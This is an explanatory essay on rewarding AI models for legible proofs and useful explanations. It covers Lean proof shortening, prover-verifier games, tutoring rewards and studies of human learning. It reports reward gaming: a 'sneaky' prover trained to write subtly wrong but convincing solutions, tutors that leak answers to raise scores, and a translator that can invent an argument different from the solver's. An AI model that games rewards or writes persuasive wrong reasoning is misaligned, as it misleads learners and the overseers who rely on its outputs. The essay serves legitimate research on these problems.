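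Some of this work began almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, divides the argument into three stages. Arithmetic puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, analysis uses that limit to rule out zeros of the zeta function on one side of a critical line, and a symmetry rules them out on the other. Nearly all the difficulty is in the arithmetic. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it adopts without a full proof. Many people want to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

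### Rewarding short proofs

If proofs are hard to follow because they are too long, an obvious remedy is to reward shorter ones. Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite Lean proofs. If x is the original proof, y the new one and |x| the number of tokens in x, the reward is

R = (|x| − |y|) / |x|

when Lean accepts y and y is no longer than x, and zero otherwise. A valid proof of half the length earns 0.5. The model needs no human examples, because Lean and a token counter supply the whole reward.

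Applying the model repeatedly, each time starting from the shortest valid proof so far, improved the results. The average proof length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on a standard set of competition problems, and from 1,468 to 811 on a harder set. The average reduction per proof was 87% on the first set, 57% on the second, and 50% for four of Seed-Prover's olympiad proofs.

The most striking case is a proof that

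∫₀¹ x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) dx = 22/7 − π,

which went from 1,097 tokens to 76. The short version rewrites the fraction as x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²). Someone who knows school calculus can integrate that term by term and see where both 22/7 and π come from. The long proof contained the same identity, surrounded by steps that added nothing.

The rest of the short proof is a few commands that make Lean simplify the expressions automatically. Each command takes up only a token or two, however much work it does, so the reward favours using them even where a reader would prefer to see the steps. Gu and colleagues themselves list needless use of powerful automation among the faults of machine-written proofs. Their main results are about the proofs' length, how fast Lean checks them and how useful they are for training other provers, none of which requires a person to read a proof.

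Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, proposes measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Concepts that readers already know would then add almost nothing to the measured size, and a proof that repeated a pattern many times would score badly until somebody named the pattern. Like Wilkenfeld's account of understanding, the idea comes from minimum description length. It also explains why the right length depends on the reader, since a number theorist and a student know different definitions and theorems.

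The Riemann proof has since become much shorter. Volunteers first tried deleting code that the final theorem didn't use, but Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this could remove only about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a complete rewrite, produced with Claude, in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, a reduction of more than 99%. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, with a clearer structure and many more notes for human readers.

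The edition meant for people is four times as long as the compact one. If we count lines instead of tokens, a model trained on Gu and colleagues' reward would score about 0.75 for turning the readable edition into the compact one. Removing redundancy from a bloated proof probably helps readers, but past some point a shorter proof becomes harder to follow, and the reward does not measure where that point is.

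### Provers, verifiers and the legibility tax

Another approach is to reward legibility, which is how easily a reader or a weaker checker can follow and verify an output. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a game between a strong model, the prover, and a weak one, the verifier. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but the prover was pre-trained with roughly a thousand times as much computation as the verifier. They worked on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

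1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some of them wrong.
2. The verifier trains to predict which solutions are right.
3. The prover then trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The new sneaky solutions join the verifier's training data, so the same trick stops working, and the cycle repeats until the sneaky prover can no longer fool the verifier.

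In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya. Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36, an easy error to notice. By the third round, the verifier's training had forced the prover to make a subtler mistake. Its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied by the wrong number, making Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 75.

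OpenAI also asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer as on solutions from a less heavily trained one. But they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those it wrote before training. This is encouraging because no one had specified what makes a solution clear. At least on this one collection of simple problems, training against a weak model was enough to keep solutions easy for people to judge.

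The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their final scores as 60% and 80%. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by training two separate models, a solver and a translator. The solver is rewarded only for correct answers. The translator rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, and it loses reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers, as in the original game. The table shows accuracy on new grade-school problems.

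| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it preserved almost all of the accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less clear, because that model had to write its checkable proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee suggest may explain part of its poor score. They didn't test the translations on people, but they noticed that the outputs became shorter and better structured. An earlier trial with an even smaller verifier had improved legibility much less, so the choice of verifier evidently matters.

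A translation counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so the translator can invent a different argument for that answer. This doesn't harm a pupil who wants to learn how to solve the problem, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how the solver reached its answer.

Both versions of the game aim for a verifier that accepts every right solution the prover writes and rejects every wrong solution that anyone could write. For formal proofs, Lean's kernel comes very close to this, and it is far simpler than any language model. Alpöge's 17 million lines are therefore about as checkable as a proof can be, but people still learn very little from them. A weak verifier helps readers only if roughly the same things are hard for both. Even then, OpenAI's experiment tested whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones, not whether they could solve the next problem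 themselves.

### Scoring the reader

A more direct reward would test the reader. Someone takes a test, reads the explanation and takes a test again, and the reward is

gain = score after − score before.

Suppose a model writes four explanations of the seasons for readers who initially answer 30% of questions correctly. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Explanation | Readers' rating of their understanding | Same questions, straight after | New questions, straight after | New questions, a month later |
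|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but satisfying: the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer | 4.8 out of 5 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A list of the answers to the test | 3.5 | 95% | 35% | 30% |
| A clear account of the Earth's tilt | 4.2 | 75% | 70% | 45% |
| The same account, but readers work out some cases themselves | 3.4 | 65% | 65% | 60% |

Training would favour a different explanation depending on which column was used as the reward. On the immediate test, the list of answers raises scores by 65 points and the clear account by only 45. On new questions a month later, the list produces no gain, and the version that made readers do some of the work produces the largest gain, 30 points.

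Subtracting readers' starting scores from their final scores matters mainly when the model can choose its topic or its readers. Rewarding only the final score would then favour explaining things that people already know. The model could also exploit a reward for gain, by finding the people who know least. If the software assigns readers to explanations at random, their average starting score doesn't depend on the explanation, so the subtraction only reduces noise. When GRPO compares eight explanations tested on identical copies of one simulated reader, the starting score cancels completely, as the prediction without a chain of thought did in the method of Hatamizadeh and colleagues.

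### Leaked answers and assisted practice

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor with a reward of this kind. The tutor discusses a mathematics problem with a simulated pupil, another language model. The pupil then attempts the problem several times, and the share of successful attempts is the main part of the reward. Judge models also check the conversation, and the tutor loses reward if they flag it for giving the answer away or teaching badly.

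When the researchers removed the penalty, the tutor mostly told the pupil the solution, which is the best policy when the reward depends on whether the pupil can now solve that problem. With the penalty, the tutor gave away far fewer answers and performed about as well overall as commercial models that were much larger, though the pupil's success rate was somewhat lower. But a penalty only discourages giveaways that a judge recognises. A tutor could still lead the pupil through so many small steps that only a sum is left to do, and the final test would use the same problem.

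*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils practised mathematics with one of two GPT-4 tutors or without AI. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other was told to give hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes. All the pupils then took an exam without any help. The table compares both tutor groups with the pupils who had no AI.

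| Tutor | Score while practising with help | Score on the exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Hints, with teachers' material | 127% higher | About the same |

A reward based on the practice scores would have been very high for both tutors. But the exam showed that pupils with the ordinary chatbot learned less than they would have alone, probably because they used it to get answers. The tutor that gave hints avoided most of this harm, but its pupils didn't learn measurably more than they would have by practising without AI.

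Other tutors have done better. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard, using 194 students who each tried both methods on different topics. The typical score rose from 2.75 to 4.5 with the tutor and to 3.5 in class. The teachers had designed the tutor carefully around the lesson. The students took the test straight afterwards, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered later.

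*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi (2025), reports a partial test of transfer. In five British secondary schools, human tutors supervised a model's messages to pupils and approved 76.4% of them with almost no changes. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The trial had only 165 pupils, so the true difference could well be smaller. But if the model had given away answers on one topic, that would hardly have helped pupils solve problems on another.

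These three trials used pupils' learning to evaluate a finished tutor, and none of them trained a model on the results. Once pupils' scores become the reward, training encourages the tutor to find the easiest way to raise them. If every test on the seasons asks about Australia, the tutor can raise scores by telling pupils that Australia has summer in December. Sarangi and Salam's model similarly learned the patterns of one collection of stories, but here the pupil would do the memorising.

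### Real and simulated readers

Real readers are expensive mainly because each person can learn about a topic for the first time only once. A modest training run might make 500 updates, each using eight explanations of 64 topics. That is 256,000 explanations, and each needs at least one reader who hasn't already studied the topic. The scores would also be noisy. If readers' test scores typically vary by 20 percentage points, telling apart two explanations whose average gains differ by 5 points takes about 250 readers for each. Training needs fewer readers per explanation because it averages over many updates, but a developer who wants to know which of two explanations is better needs the full number.

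Simulated readers solve this problem because software can restore a model to exactly the same state before giving it each of eight explanations. Yu and colleagues' measure of sufficiency is a simple test of this kind, in which a second model tries to reach an answer by following the steps.

Using a language model as the pupil is a problem because it has usually read about the seasons many times, and telling it to behave like a twelve-year-old doesn't remove that knowledge. A vague hint might remind it of the right answer without helping a real twelve-year-old. The model also doesn't get bored by long explanations. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about exams also applies here. A good teacher's explanation deals with the few mistakes that people commonly make, and if simulated pupils make different ones, training will produce explanations that correct the wrong mistakes.

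OpenAI's prover-verifier game is the best evidence that simulated readers can work anyway, because solutions that a weak model could check were also easier for people to judge. But the task was to judge whether simple arithmetic was right or wrong, and learning a new idea from an explanation may depend much more on what the reader already believes. A developer could test this by giving the same explanations to a few hundred people and seeing whether the ones that help the simulated readers most also help the people. She would need to repeat the test during training, because the policy will keep moving towards whatever helps the simulated readers in particular.

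### Readers who wrongly feel they understand

People are poor judges of whether an explanation helped them, though asking them would be much easier than measuring what they learned. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, cylinder locks and helicopters. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Later they answered a question that tested their understanding, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards. Their ratings of what they had known fell as they discovered how little they could explain.

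Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was much smaller for facts, such as countries' capitals, and for film plots. They suggested that people confuse what they can work out while looking at a device with what they know without it in view. A reader with a clear explanation still on the screen could easily make the same mistake.

Explanations that feel better can also teach less. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) assigned Harvard physics students either to polished lectures or to classes where they had to work on problems themselves. The students who worked on problems scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less. A reward based on the students' ratings would have trained a teacher to lecture. Similarly, in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did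 worse on the exam but didn't think they had.

A developer who can collect only ratings could at least ask readers to write their own explanation before rating, since doing so lowered the inflated ratings in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. This would help with readers who discover that they have nothing to write. It would help less with someone who has just read that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, because that person can write a fluent but wrong explanation of the seasons.

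### Delayed and transfer tests

A delayed test can reverse the result of an immediate one. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had some students read a short passage for four sessions, while others read it for one session and tried to recall it for three. After five minutes, the students who only read remembered 83% of the passage's ideas, compared with 71% for those who practiced recall. After a week, the figures were 40% and 61%. A model trained on the five-minute scores would learn to recommend rereading, even though it leaves people remembering less a week later.

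The delay also makes training very slow. If each of 500 updates had to wait a week for its scores, the run would take almost ten years. A developer could instead collect delayed scores once, train a reward model to predict them from the text of an explanation, and use its predictions as the reward. This would be fast, but the policy could exploit the reward model's errors, as it does with models of human preference. Simulated readers don't help much here, because a model has the whole explanation available while it is in context and retains none of it afterward unless somebody trains the model on the text.

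Transfer tests deal with different faults, because neither a list of answers nor practice on one template helps with questions that the tutor and the pupil haven't seen. They also fit accounts of understanding that stress abilities, including Avigad's, since they measure what readers can now do. But somebody has to keep writing new questions and decide how far they should be from the original lesson. Readers can answer questions that are too close with a memorised pattern, while almost nobody improves on questions that are too far away, whichever explanation they read. When the difference between two explanations falls from 5 points to 2.5, the number of readers needed for each to detect it rises from about 250 to about 1,000.

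For these reasons, delayed and transfer tests may be more useful to developers as occasional checks than as rewards. A small trial every few weeks could show whether the score used in training still correlates with lasting learning. If it no longer did, developers could change the questions or stop training before the tutor got worse.

In research mathematics, even an occasional check could take a very long time. Avigad gives the example of Riemann's 1859 work on the zeta function, which made it possible for Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem 37 years later, in 1896.
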